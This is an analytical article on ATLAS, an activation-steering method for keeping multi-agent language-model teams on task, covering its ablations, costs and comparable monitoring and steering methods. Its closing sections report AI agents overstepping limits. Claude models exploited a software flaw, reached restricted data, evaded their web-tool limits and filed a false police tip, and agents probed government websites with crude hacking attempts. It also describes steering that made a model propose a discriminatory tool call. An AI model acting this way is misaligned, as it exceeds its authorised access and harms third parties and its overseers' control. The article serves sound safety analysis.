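The episodes are short compared with the seven days of work in Jha's example of the doctor agent. The tests stop at 200 turns and 128,000 tokens, and all the users, employees and robots are simulated. Pramanik and colleagues note that teams that change permissions, rely on untrusted memory or create new agents as they work would need further testing.

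The University of Florida says that ATLAS does not affect performance. It improved performance on these tests, but Pramanik and colleagues did not check whether constant steering harms abilities that the assigned work doesn't use. For example, an agent held close to its task description might be worse at handling an unexpected but legitimate request.

The models in the text-based teams are also old. They date from 2023 to 2025, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable. It is encouraging that gains were similar for models with 8 billion and 72 billion parameters, but both models come from earlier generations. Newer models drifted little on their own in the stock-trading tests by Menon and colleagues, so ATLAS would have less to correct.

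Hu and colleagues found that a memory system that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one. Adding MemOS raised GPT-4.1-mini's average on EverMemBench from 37.4% to 42.6%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.6% with the complete chats, and replacing them with entries from any of the four memory systems lowered its score by 13 to 20 points. ATLAS works differently, so it may not have this problem, but finding out would require testing it on a current model.

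No other group appears to have published a replication by early December 2026, a month after the paper came out. An independent comparison could follow the example of *RippleMem*, which tested several memory systems on EverMemBench with the settings that the benchmark's creators had reported, and used one model for all the answers. Doing the same for ATLAS would require its code and the full instructions for every agent.

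## How much of the improvement comes from steering the model?

ATLAS combines steering with role instructions, a written memory and a Monitor, and any of these could have produced its 4.8-point lead over MemoryArena-Agent on EverMemBench. To find out which parts matter, Pramanik and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the test. They ran these on EverMemBench, using the twelve-agent team on Qwen3-8B.

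| Part removed | Score (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full ATLAS) | 54.1 | |
| Steering | 52.1 | 2.0 |
| Updating the task anchor after a change of objective | 51.2 | 2.9 |
| The Monitor | 49.6 | 4.5 |
| The role anchor | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Updates to the state memory | 48.9 | 5.2 |

MemoryArena-Agent scored 49.3, so steering accounts for 2.0 points of the lead and the rest of the ATLAS pipeline for 2.8. Each score is an average of three runs that typically varied by about 0.7 points, which gives the 2.0 a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points either way. Steering probably helps on this test, but it could add anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

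Every method used the same Monitor, so it can't explain ATLAS's lead, even though removing it lowered the score by 4.5 points. There are no ablations on the other tests, so nobody outside the team can tell how much steering contributed to the robot results, where ATLAS had its largest advantage.

The five losses add up to 19.6 points, but full ATLAS is only 12.8 points better than the prompt-only team, so the losses cannot be separate shares of the improvement. If two parts work only as a pair, removing either one loses the benefit of both, and adding up the losses counts that benefit twice. When parts do overlapping work, the sum can instead be too low. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing because its clone does the work,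 so every agent appears worthless.

### Steering with some of the anchors was worse than not steering

Pramanik and colleagues also tried every combination of the three anchors in the kernel. Removing all three would leave nothing to strengthen, so the no-steering variant serves as the case with no anchors. The growth limits below are calculated from the published formula, assuming equal weights for the anchors.

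| Anchors in the kernel | Most that any direction can grow | Score (%) | Compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 52.1 | |
| Task | 5% | 46.8 | −5.3 |
| Role | 5% | 47.6 | −4.5 |
| State | 5% | 48.3 | −3.8 |
| Task and state | 10% | 49.1 | −3.0 |
| Task and role | 10% | 50.4 | −1.7 |
| Role and state | 10% | 51.6 | −0.5 |
| All three | 15% | 54.1 | +2.0 |

Only the full kernel beat the team without steering. On these numbers, an operator with a good task description but no role descriptions or current facts would do better to leave steering off.

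This changes the meaning of the 5.0-point loss from removing the role anchor. Without that anchor, ATLAS still steers with the task and state anchors, and it does 3.0 points worse than with no steering. So 3.0 of the 5.0 points are harm from incomplete steering, and the other 2.0 are the lost benefit of full steering over none.

The state anchor also has to stay current. When Pramanik and colleagues froze the state memory at its starting facts, the agents scored 48.9, compared with 50.4 without the state anchor. Steering towards old facts was apparently worse than leaving the anchor out.

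Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on using all three anchors together. One possible reason is that an agent that ATLAS pushes only towards its task might neglect its role or the latest facts.

But the size of these effects is surprising. The correction is a sum of three pieces, one for each anchor, and leaving out an anchor does not change the other pieces. On their own, the pieces lowered the score by 5.3, 4.5 and 3.8 points, a total of 13.6, yet together they raised it by 2.0. The changes to the hidden states are also tiny, since stretching some directions by 5% turns a hidden state by at most 1.4 degrees.

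Other agents have also had parts that hurt alone but helped in combination. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require several pieces of evidence, adding structured reasoning to tools lowered a small model's score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to a version that also had planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. These reversals were exceptions, and a formula that added up a separate effect for each component explained 92% of the variation in Liu's scores. For the full ATLAS kernel, adding up separate effects gets even the direction of the overall effect wrong.

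### The case that the directions matter

Pramanik and colleagues ran two further experiments to show that ATLAS works because of the particular directions it strengthens. In one, they used the anchors in other ways or replaced them with random directions.

| Version | What it does | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ATLAS | Adds the anchor texts to each agent's instructions as reminders | 48.9 |
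| Retrieval ATLAS | Uses the anchors to rank memories and summaries | 49.8 |
| Random-subspace ATLAS | Steers towards random directions | 47.8 |
| Orthogonalized ATLAS | Sets the three anchors at right angles, then steers | 50.3 |
| Full ATLAS | Steers with overlapping anchors | 54.1 |

Reminders and better retrieval did not work as well as steering with the same information, so Pramanik and colleagues argue that the correction has to happen inside the model. Steering in random directions did worst, which they take as evidence that an arbitrary disturbance at the steered layer would not help. They attribute the 3.8-point gap between the full and orthogonalized versions to orthogonalization removing the overlap between anchors.

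The other experiment deleted the anchor directions from the hidden states. The score fell 7.2 points, from 54.1 to 46.9. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.8 points. The paper concludes that the model uses the anchor directions, and its abstract cites this comparison as evidence.

All of these results are in the direction the theory predicts, but several are hard to reconcile with the no-steering score or with one another.

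### Why did the team do so well without steering?

The abstract also states that supplying the anchors through prompts or retrieval recovers 4.3 points less than ATLAS. That figure compares full ATLAS with Retrieval ATLAS, which scored 49.8. The no-steering variant, which also leaves the hidden states unchanged, scored 52.1, so working inside the model adds 2.0 points over this stronger alternative.

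It is unclear why the no-steering variant beat Prompt ATLAS by 3.2 points. Pramanik and colleagues say they kept the team and its memory system the same in all these versions, so Prompt ATLAS should be the no-steering variant plus reminders of the task, role and current facts.

The reminders may have done harm. In Liu's experiments, each addition was a block of instructions in the prompt, and a small model about the size of Qwen3-8B scored 0.177 with all five additions and 0.233 with tools alone. But reminders of the goal usually helped in tests by Dongre and colleagues, and a reminder seems well suited to an agent that loses track of its role.

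Alternatively, the no-steering variant may have had something that Prompt ATLAS lacked. Pramanik and colleagues write that the variant kept role stabilization, state refresh and task-switch correction. By their definitions, these are the role anchor, the updates to the state memory and the updates to the task anchor, which are all parts of the kernel. In the published algorithm, the kernel affects the agents only through steering, so these parts should do nothing when steering is off.

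That leaves the role instructions, the written memory and the agents that check one another's work. RAG-Mem had the same roles, the same Monitor and a searchable shared memory, but scored 46.6. The description of ATLAS does not explain why its written memory or role instructions are 5.5 points better. The difference may come from the agents' full instructions, which the paper does not include.

### Can a tiny random change do so much harm?

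Steering towards random directions lowered the score to 47.8, 4.3 points below the no-steering variant. Some harm from random steering is normal, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also reports that it lowered accuracy on several tasks. But the drop in ATLAS is hard to explain, because its version of random steering should have changed very little.

The kernel can cover at most 60 directions. On average, 60 random directions contain 60/4,096, or about 1.5%, of a hidden state's squared length, so the part of the state along them is about 12% as long as the whole. Strengthening that part by at most 15% adds a piece no longer than 1.8% of the hidden state's length, while deleting it removes the entire 12%.

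| Change to random directions | Size of the change, relative to the hidden state | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening them | At most 1.8% | 4.3 |
| Deleting them | About 12% | 0.8 |

One of the changes was at least six times smaller than the other but did five times the damage. These sizes are estimates from the published settings, and Pramanik and colleagues do not compare the two experiments this way. They describe the deletion test as using held-out episodes in which the agents were coherent, so the conditions may have differed. But the score with nothing deleted was 54.1, the same as in the ordinary test.

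The real anchors show a similar mismatch. The team scored 46.9 with every task, role and state direction deleted, and 46.8 with only the task directions strengthened, by no more than 5%.

### One score that doesn't fit

If the team scored about 48 without steering, most of these puzzles would disappear, and only the 52.1 would be far from what one would expect. Steering towards random directions barely changes the hidden states, so its score of 47.8 should be close to the score without steering. The three kernels with a single anchor also scored close to 48, between 46.8 and 48.3. Compared with a baseline of 48, reminders and retrieval would have helped slightly, as one would expect, and kernels with two anchors would have helped more.

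If the true score without steering is about 48, steering adds around 6 points. That is more than ATLAS's lead over MemoryArena-Agent, so ATLAS without steering would score slightly lower than MemoryArena-Agent. If the true score is 52.1, steering adds 2.0 points, and very small changes to one layer can lower the team's score by more than 5 points.

If the true baseline is 48, the no-steering run must have differed from the others in some undocumented way. If it is 52.1, the team must be extremely sensitive to small changes, which fits poorly with the mild effect of deleting random directions or moving the correction by two layers. The undocumented difference seems somewhat more likely, but it is inferred from the pattern of scores, and 52.1 is the only direct measurement. Until Pramanik and colleagues explain the discrepancy, 2.0 points is the best-supported estimate of what steering adds.

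The results for different steering strengths fit either account. The score was 51.4 with the strength α at 0.05, 53.2 at 0.10, 54.1 at the default of 0.15 and 53.6 at 0.20. If the score without steering was 48, it rose quickly and then leveled off; if it was 52.1, it dipped slightly before rising, although a dip of 0.7 points could be chance. Above 0.10 the setting made little difference, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of α.

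### Was the deletion test fair?

Deleting 60 anchor directions removes far more of a hidden state than deleting 60 random ones. In the pilot study, coherent turns had an average alignment of 0.81 with the anchors. Squaring that shows that the anchor directions contain about 66% of a typical hidden state's squared length, compared with 1.5% for the random directions. The larger loss from deleting the anchors may partly reflect how much of the hidden state Pramanik and colleagues deleted, regardless of what the directions represent.

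Deleting the same number of random directions is a common control. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used it when testing whether models rely on grammatical information. A well-known weakness is that it cannot show whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction or would also follow from deleting another direction the model measurably uses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this flaw in its own experiment. *DecodeShare* (2026) addresses it by choosing or scaling the control so that both deletions change the hidden states by the same amount.

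*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) applies this stricter control. Deleting a direction associated with vision from a 7-billion-parameter model had an effect of 15.2 percentage points. Deleting 20 random directions one at a time, with each deletion scaled to be as large as the real one, had an average effect of −1.9 points, and none came near 15.2. A similar result for ATLAS would be much stronger evidence than the 7.2 and 0.8.

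Even with a fair control, a drop in the score does not show which information mattered. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated an experiment that deletes parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the hidden states of BERT, an older language model. The original method removed 765 directions and cut the model's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 15%. Removing 765 random directions cut it to 5%, so the drop was weak evidence that the model relied on grammar. A more precise method removed only 45 directions and lowered accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy recovered fully after the grammatical labels were put back.

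ATLAS's anchors are probably not that precise, since they may include general features of English. Deleting those features would hurt the team even if they were unrelated to its task.

The deletion also cancels the steering, whether it comes before or after the correction, because ATLAS changes only the part of a hidden state that lies along the anchor directions, and that is the part deleted. If the loss of steering accounts for 2.0 of the 7.2 points, as the direct measurement suggests, only 5.2 points come from deleting what the model itself had put there. If it accounts for about 6, very little of the effect comes from deleting the model's own content.

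### Does the overlap between anchors matter?

Orthogonalized ATLAS sets the anchors at right angles, which removes the overlap between them but also weakens the correction. In the full kernel, shared directions can grow by up to 15%. After orthogonalization, every direction belongs to one anchor and can grow by at most 5%, assuming equal weights and the same α.

The full kernel with α set to 0.05 has the same 5% limit as the separated anchors but keeps the overlap. It scored 51.4, compared with 50.3 for the separated anchors and 54.1 for the default. A weaker correction could therefore account for 2.7 of the 3.8 points that Pramanik and colleagues attribute to the loss of overlap. The remaining 1.1 is within the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect because lowering α also weakens the directions that belong to only one anchor, to about 1.7%.

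A fairer test would set α to 0.45 for the separated anchors. This would let their directions grow by 15%, which is within the cap on the correction. If the score stayed near 50, overlap would be the more convincing explanation.

### Does ATLAS help a single agent?

The paper has no evidence that any of the improvement comes from steering the model. The one-agent figures for ATLAS match the baseline's, even in the 28,400 tokens used per episode, and were probably copied from it.

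The doctor example in the University of Florida release involves only one agent, and the method doesn't require a team. ATLAS could build a kernel from a lone agent's task, role and current facts. Using one agent would also make a cleaner test of steering, because there would be no Monitor or other agents to catch its mistakes.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The easiest first step is to run full ATLAS with α set to 0 and change nothing else. This should reproduce the no-steering score of 52.1. If the result is closer to 48, something besides steering differed in the earlier comparison, and steering raises the score by about three times as much as in the published ablation.

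A fuller experiment would follow Liu's design and test every combination of three choices:

- steering on or off;
- reminders of the task, role and current facts in the prompts, or no reminders;
- ATLAS's written memory and role instructions, or those of MemoryArena-Agent.

That makes eight teams. If steering adds about the same amount to all of them, it works independently of the rest of the pipeline, and users could add it to the memory system they already have. If it adds little once the reminders are present, text would do the same job with fewer resources. Comparing the two memory systems with steering off would show where the other 2.8 points come from.

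The team with steering should also run with two substitutes for the real directions, scaled to produce corrections of the same size. The first would be random directions. By the estimates above, these would have to roughly double in strength to move a hidden state as far as ATLAS can, whereas the real ones grow by 15%. The second would be directions taken from unrelated texts of the same length, such as a recipe or a description of another team's project. If anchors made from a recipe worked as well as the real ones, the benefit would come from strengthening general features of language. If only the real anchors helped, that would be good evidence that ATLAS works by reinforcing the model's own task, role and facts.

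## How does ATLAS compare with other ways of keeping agents on task, and what does it cost?

Most ways of keeping agents on task work on the text or software around the model rather than on its hidden states. They need different kinds of access, and all of them can let mistakes through. Suppose the Planner from the conference example is about to plan around the old $50,000 budget after the client has cut it to $30,000.

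| Method | What it changes | What the operator must control | How the old budget can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | The agent's instructions | The prompt | The Planner ignores the reminder, or the reminder is out of date |
| External memory, such as A-MEM | The facts an agent can look up | The prompt and a database | The search returns the old figure |
| Limits on information and tools, as in ALARA | What an agent can see and do | The software around the model | Planning is the Planner's job, so the plan breaks no rule |
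| Checks on finished messages | Which messages reach other agents | The software that passes messages on | The checker has the old figure too |
| Steering, as in ATLAS | Hidden states | The running model | The anchors lack the new figure, or the correction is too weak |

An operator can combine these methods, as ATLAS does.

Limits can give the firmest guarantee. If the software refuses every edit that the Memory-Reader attempts, those edits fail however far it has drifted, while steering only makes the attempt less likely. But agents under ALARA-Scoped still used forbidden information or tools in 9.3% of turns. Pramanik and colleagues write in one place that ALARA-Scoped enforces each agent's access, and in another they call it "prompt-level scoping". Real enforcement would have blocked those turns, so at least some of the limits were probably just instructions. The lower rate with ATLAS,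 6.8%, therefore doesn't show that steering is better than enforced limits.

The University of Florida contrasts ATLAS with correcting an agent's answers after the fact, but Pramanik and colleagues describe controllers that act before other agents see a message. They compare the finished message with a written statement of the agent's role and repair it before it enters the shared conversation. These controllers work with both open and closed models, which makes them the obvious alternative for anyone who can't access a model's hidden states, but the ATLAS tests don't include one for comparison. Within ATLAS, removing the Monitor lowered performance by more than twice as many points as removing steering did, so checking is worth having.

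### Earlier ways of steering

Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition (ActAdd) in 2023. It runs a model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden states as it generates text. For the ATLAS comparison, Pramanik and colleagues used pairs of prompts specific to each role.

ActAdd adds the same fixed vector to every hidden state, so it avoids the risk that a correction will push a drifted agent further the wrong way, as ATLAS can. The advantage of ATLAS is that its directions change with the task and the facts.

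Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), which Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, starts from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. It keeps the directions in the model's activations most closely associated with the wanted examples and removes those most associated with the unwanted ones. Given examples of a model acting as a race car driver, SEA could partly remove that behaviour, which ATLAS cannot do.

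Both methods need examples of what to avoid, while ATLAS needs only a description of what the agent should be doing. This helps teams starting a new job, who usually have a task description but no collection of failures.

Activation capping, which corrects a hidden state only when it falls below a minimum, needs data on what is normal for the model. *The Assistant Axis* set its minimum at the 25th percentile of values from 912,000 responses, in which models acted either as the usual assistant or as other characters. That percentile is close to the assistant's average.

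*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums based on English do not carry over to other languages. A model behaving normally in another language could fall below the English minimum, and capping would correct it unnecessarily. ATLAS has no minimum, but its anchors could have a similar problem if the role description is in English and the agent works in Spanish. Pramanik and colleagues report no tests of this.

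### Steering what agents do with tools

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write a refusal and propose the harmful tool call in the same response. A checker that reads only the prose would let that response through.

PRISM looks for a direction in hidden-state space associated with unsafe calls. Bonás and colleagues gave models requests involving discrimination, invasion of privacy, deception or manipulation, and sampled four responses to each. They then took a weighted average of the hidden states from just before each response. Each request's weight was its share of unsafe responses minus the overall average. If 25% of all responses are unsafe, a request with two unsafe responses out of four has a weight of +0.25, and a request with none has −0.25. Subtracting the average cancels much of what the requests have in common, a step that the published ATLAS method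 lacks.

The researchers used 35 scenarios to find the direction, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept all translations of a scenario in the same group, so no test scenario had been used earlier in another language.

Steering Llama-3.1-8B away from the unsafe direction cut its unsafe calls in Arabic by 21.95 percentage points. The researchers derived the direction from five other languages and used no Arabic examples to find or tune it. This is encouraging for ATLAS because it suggests that some directions keep their meaning across languages, even though the minimums used in capping do not.

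Bonás and colleagues also moved directions from small models to larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran harmless requests through both models and fitted a linear map from one set of hidden states to the other. Such a map might let the mixed ATLAS team share one state memory, so that the Planner's model could use a direction from the Memory-Writer's model. But the two models in each PRISM pair came from the same family, while the mixed team uses models from six families.

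Steering can also make a model less safe. In one scenario, an employer asks for a filter that excludes job candidates who went to public school or live in low-income neighbourhoods. Ministral-3-14B refused and made no tool call. When the researchers pushed its hidden states the other way, it proposed a tool call that applied the filter. Anyone with enough access to run ATLAS could do the same.

PRISM is better evidence than the ATLAS paper that steering can change what an agent does, because its main outcome is the tool call and its conditions differ only in the steering. It is not evidence about drift, because each test in the main experiment was a single request, and Bonás and colleagues recorded the proposed calls without running them.

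### Detecting trouble without correcting it

Some methods read hidden states without changing them, so they cannot damage the model's output, but they still need access to the model. Someone has to decide what happens after an alarm, such as stopping the agent, trying again or asking a person.

In *Get my drift?* (2024), "task drift" means that an agent reads a web page or email containing someone else's instructions and starts following them, which is a different problem from the one ATLAS addresses. The paper's method compares the model's hidden states before and after it reads the outside text to detect whether the model has left the user's task. It worked on six models and on kinds of attack that were not in its training data. This comparison is closer to Jha's two MRI scans than anything in ATLAS is.

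*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) is a method for detecting hallucinations, or made-up answers. It calculates how variation in the hidden states of the most recent tokens is spread over different directions, then passes 22 such measurements to a small classifier that tracks them over time. Both EigenTrack and ATLAS use eigenvalues, but ATLAS compares hidden states with a description of the job, while EigenTrack needs only labelled examples of good and bad answers.

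EigenTrack's best classifier had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.94 on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The test was somewhat artificial, because Ettori and colleagues produced the hallucinations by asking questions about an unrelated passage. That mismatch may be easier to detect than an outdated budget in an otherwise sensible plan. Still, an AUROC accounts for false alarms, and Pramanik and colleagues have not published one for their drift threshold.

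### Can a formula predict when a chatbot will turn bad?

Neil Johnson, a physics professor at George Washington University, and Frank Yingjie Huo, a doctoral student there, try to predict bad output before it appears. Their study came out in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Johnson and Huo (2026) had already set out the formula in February in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*.

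They represent good output by a vector B and bad output by a vector D. For a question about the shape of the Earth, B is the average hidden state for six phrases that mean "round" and D is the average for six that mean "flat". Each earlier part of the conversation is a vector P. The formula compares them using dot products, which come from multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is

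n* = Σ (P·B − P·D)·exp(P·B/T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B)·exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number, where T is a scaling constant. The top of the fraction is the lead that the conversation so far gives to good output. The bottom is how much of that lead each good output uses up. It may seem odd that good output could bring bad output closer, but dot products depend on length as well as direction. If D is a long vector pointing roughly the same way as B, then B·D can be larger than B·B. If B·D is smaller, good output can continue indefinitely.

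Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a prompt A = (0.4, −0.3). Their example conversation contains A, then other content C twice, then A again. With T set to 1, the two appearances of A give good output a lead of 0.30, and each good output reduces that lead by 0.15.

- If C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards bad output, it takes away 0.28. A lead of 0.02 remains, so the output turns bad after one good output.
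- If C is (−0.2, −0.2), it adds 0.20. The lead is then 0.51, enough for four good outputs.

The content of a conversation and the order of its questions can therefore hasten or delay the change. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that models gave only undesirable answers when Johnson and Huo asked them questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in one order, and only acceptable answers when the same models got the same questions in another order.

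The February tests covered 18 combinations of model and prompt. The formula was right in 16, but always guessing that the output would turn bad immediately would have been right in 13. Europa Press reports 18 correct out of 19 for the published study, on seven models. The six models in the February tests had at most 410 million parameters, about a twentieth of Qwen3-8B. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) extends the formula to a model with 12 billion parameters. All of the named models are old and lack the safety training of modern chatbots, which Johnson and Huo say can delay or prevent the turn to bad output. The formula is promising as a warning system that needs little computation for small models on phones, but these tests provide little evidence of how it would work on a current agent with tools.

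Both February misses involved negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" has hidden states close to those for "flat", although it means the opposite. ATLAS might have the same weakness. Role descriptions often list what an agent must not do, and "You may not edit records" could add directions associated with editing records to the role anchor. Pramanik and colleagues did not compare descriptions with and without prohibitions.

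### What does an episode cost?

Pramanik and colleagues measured tokens, calls and running time on EverMemBench. All the methods below except the single agent used the twelve-agent team on Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Tokens per episode | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Agent | 28,400 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Prompt-Only | 84,700 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| SEA | 91,200 | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| ATLAS | 96,800 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
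| RAG-Mem | 107,300 | 14.1 | 19.3 |
| MemoryArena-Agent | 112,600 | 15.4 | 20.8 |
| A-MEM | 118,500 | 16.7 | 22.1 |

ATLAS took 21% less time than A-MEM and used 18% fewer tokens. Pramanik and colleagues say this is because ATLAS teams make fewer mistakes that force them to plan again. But ATLAS took 20% longer than the Prompt-Only team and used 14% more tokens. It took about four times as long as a single agent, mostly because it runs a whole team.

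The spectral calculations used for steering take less than 2% of the running time, or at most 0.35 of the 17.5 seconds. This is plausible because correcting one token takes roughly half a million multiplications (4,096 × 60, twice), while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion to process the same token. The rest of the 2.9-second difference from the Prompt-Only team must come from longer or more numerous messages and from the other parts of ATLAS.

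The University of Florida's claim that ATLAS has no impact on speed is therefore nearly true of the correction but false of the whole system, unless the comparison is with a slower memory system. The university argues in its release that ATLAS uses no extra computing resources because it needs no retraining. But retraining uses those resources before the model runs, so avoiding it doesn't show how fast the model runs afterwards. Timing the same ATLAS team with steering on and off would test the claim directly, but Pramanik and colleagues do not report those times.

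ATLAS uses tokens more efficiently with smaller teams. With five agents, it used 74,500 tokens, a third fewer than MemoryArena-Agent used with twelve, and scored slightly higher. With three agents, it kept 86% of its twelve-agent score while using 60% of the tokens.

An ATLAS episode had surprisingly few calls, 12.4, or about one for each agent. The paper does not define a call, but if it means one run of the model to write a message, the twelve agents wrote only about a dozen messages between them. The long conversations in EverMemBench would then be material that the agents read, and the agents themselves would have had little time to drift. This is only an inference from the figures, but 17.5 seconds also looks more like the time needed to answer one question than to run a team through a long job.

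### What does it take to set up?

ATLAS works without training the language model, but it has to be prepared for each model. Pramanik and colleagues used 500 conversations to choose the layer and another 50 to choose the settings.

The first step takes fairly little compute, because one pass through the model gives the hidden states at every layer. But somebody has to collect and label the conversations, which must include some that stay on the task and some that leave it. An operator could skip this step and use the middle layer, though the mixed team scored 1.3 points lower that way.

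For the second step, the researchers tried four steering strengths and three values each for the decay rate, the novelty threshold and the importance of new directions. Testing all 108 combinations on 50 conversations would take about 26 hours if each conversation took as long as an EverMemBench episode. Changing one setting at a time would take two to three hours. The mixed team requires this tuning for six models. Most nearby settings gave similar scores, so an operator using one of the tested models could probably keep the published values.

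Each new job also needs good descriptions of the task, the roles and the starting facts. Pramanik and colleagues tested how much the quality of these descriptions matters.

| Anchor descriptions | EverMemBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.1 |
| Reworded | 53.8 |
| Cut to 75% of their length | 53.6 |
| Cut to 50% | 52.4 |
| Cut to 25% | 49.2 |
| 30% of the wording corrupted | 50.1 |

Rewording the role descriptions made almost no difference, so operators don't need to find an exact wording, but shortening them did. The team scored 52.1 with steering off. Cutting the descriptions to half their length removed nearly all of steering's benefit over that score, and cutting them to a quarter brought the team below it. Writing sufficiently detailed descriptions is probably the main ongoing work that ATLAS requires. Teams of agents need written roles anyway, but a vague description does more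 damage when it also controls the hidden states.

### Who can use it?

ATLAS needs access to a model's hidden states, so anyone running an open-weight model can use it, as can laboratories with their own closed models, but customers who use a closed model through an API cannot. Pramanik and colleagues used a machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory, though not every experiment needed all eight. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-8B takes about 16 GB and fits on one good graphics card. Qwen2.5-72B takes about 145 GB, slightly more than a single H200 holds.

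Those customers cannot run the detectors either, but they can still use reminders, an external memory, limits on tools and checks on finished messages. Steering added only 2.0 points in the published ablations, so on that evidence going without it is a fairly small loss.

A company that hosts models could also run ATLAS for its customers, who would only have to supply the descriptions. The company would need a separate kernel for every agent and would have to apply the right one to each token while processing many customers' requests together. The published timings do not cover this kind of service, where the delay could be more than 2%.

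## Could ATLAS stop an agent from going rogue?

ATLAS might stop an agent that has lost track of its job, which is the failure Pramanik and colleagues designed it for. The incidents in the University of Florida's release seem to have had other causes, so ATLAS probably would not have prevented them.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects that the phrase "going rogue" treats software like a person and hides important issues. The phrase also covers several kinds of failure that need different remedies.

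### The incidents behind the announcement

The tip to the police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it reached a site that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about one of the cases. The police did not know until Anthropic told them in October. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

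Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the US. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", where a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

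That explanation fits the restricted data better than it fits the murder tip, because Fortune describes no obstacle the model had to get around in Philadelphia. The model had to invent a task for a page that collects tips, and submitting one is an obvious choice. It may simply have followed its assignment too literally on a site where a false report could do harm.

The university does not say which government websites it means. Besides Anthropic's cases, there is OpenAI's announcement on 25 September that its agents had interacted with government sites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered SEC accounts or changed SEC data.

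*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for the research lab Transluce, describes two crude, failed hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and the other against Library and Archives Canada. Agents also aggressively probed many other government sites, but the investigators found no case in which the agents obtained non-public information. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI.

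Less is known about the cause of these visits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing its agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation. Since the agents were apparently after public data, they were probably trying to complete ordinary research tasks by working around restrictions. If so, they had not drifted in the sense of the ATLAS paper, because they had not lost track of their tasks.

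### One agent, four causes

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to buy surgical gloves at the lowest price from approved suppliers. Its role allows it to read price lists and place orders of up to $5,000. The current facts include the list of approved suppliers.

The agent might lose track of its assignment. Suppose an agent is assigned to buy gloves, but a pipe bursts in the storeroom, the next 100 turns are about the damage, and the agent starts hiring plumbers. The task and role anchors still describe buying gloves, so ATLAS would strengthen whatever part of the agent's hidden state still relates to that task. This might bring the next message back to gloves, although the correction gets weaker as the agent drifts further. Of the four causes, only this one matches what Pramanik and colleagues built and tested ATLAS for.

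The agent might instead pursue its assignment in a way that nobody authorised. For example, if the cheapest supplier keeps its prices behind a login, the agent might use a nurse's password that it found in an old email. Its hidden states would probably align well with the task anchor, because it is still working on the task. Strengthening those states could make it pursue the lowest price even more intently.

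Of the three anchors, only the role anchor could restrain this agent. But ATLAS adds the anchors together with fixed weights, so an agent's permissions cannot override its goal. A written prohibition might even reinforce the behavior it forbids.

Anthropic's "persistence" belongs here. So does a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company says this willingness, motivated reasoning and its own security failures were among the reasons Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in earlier incidents.

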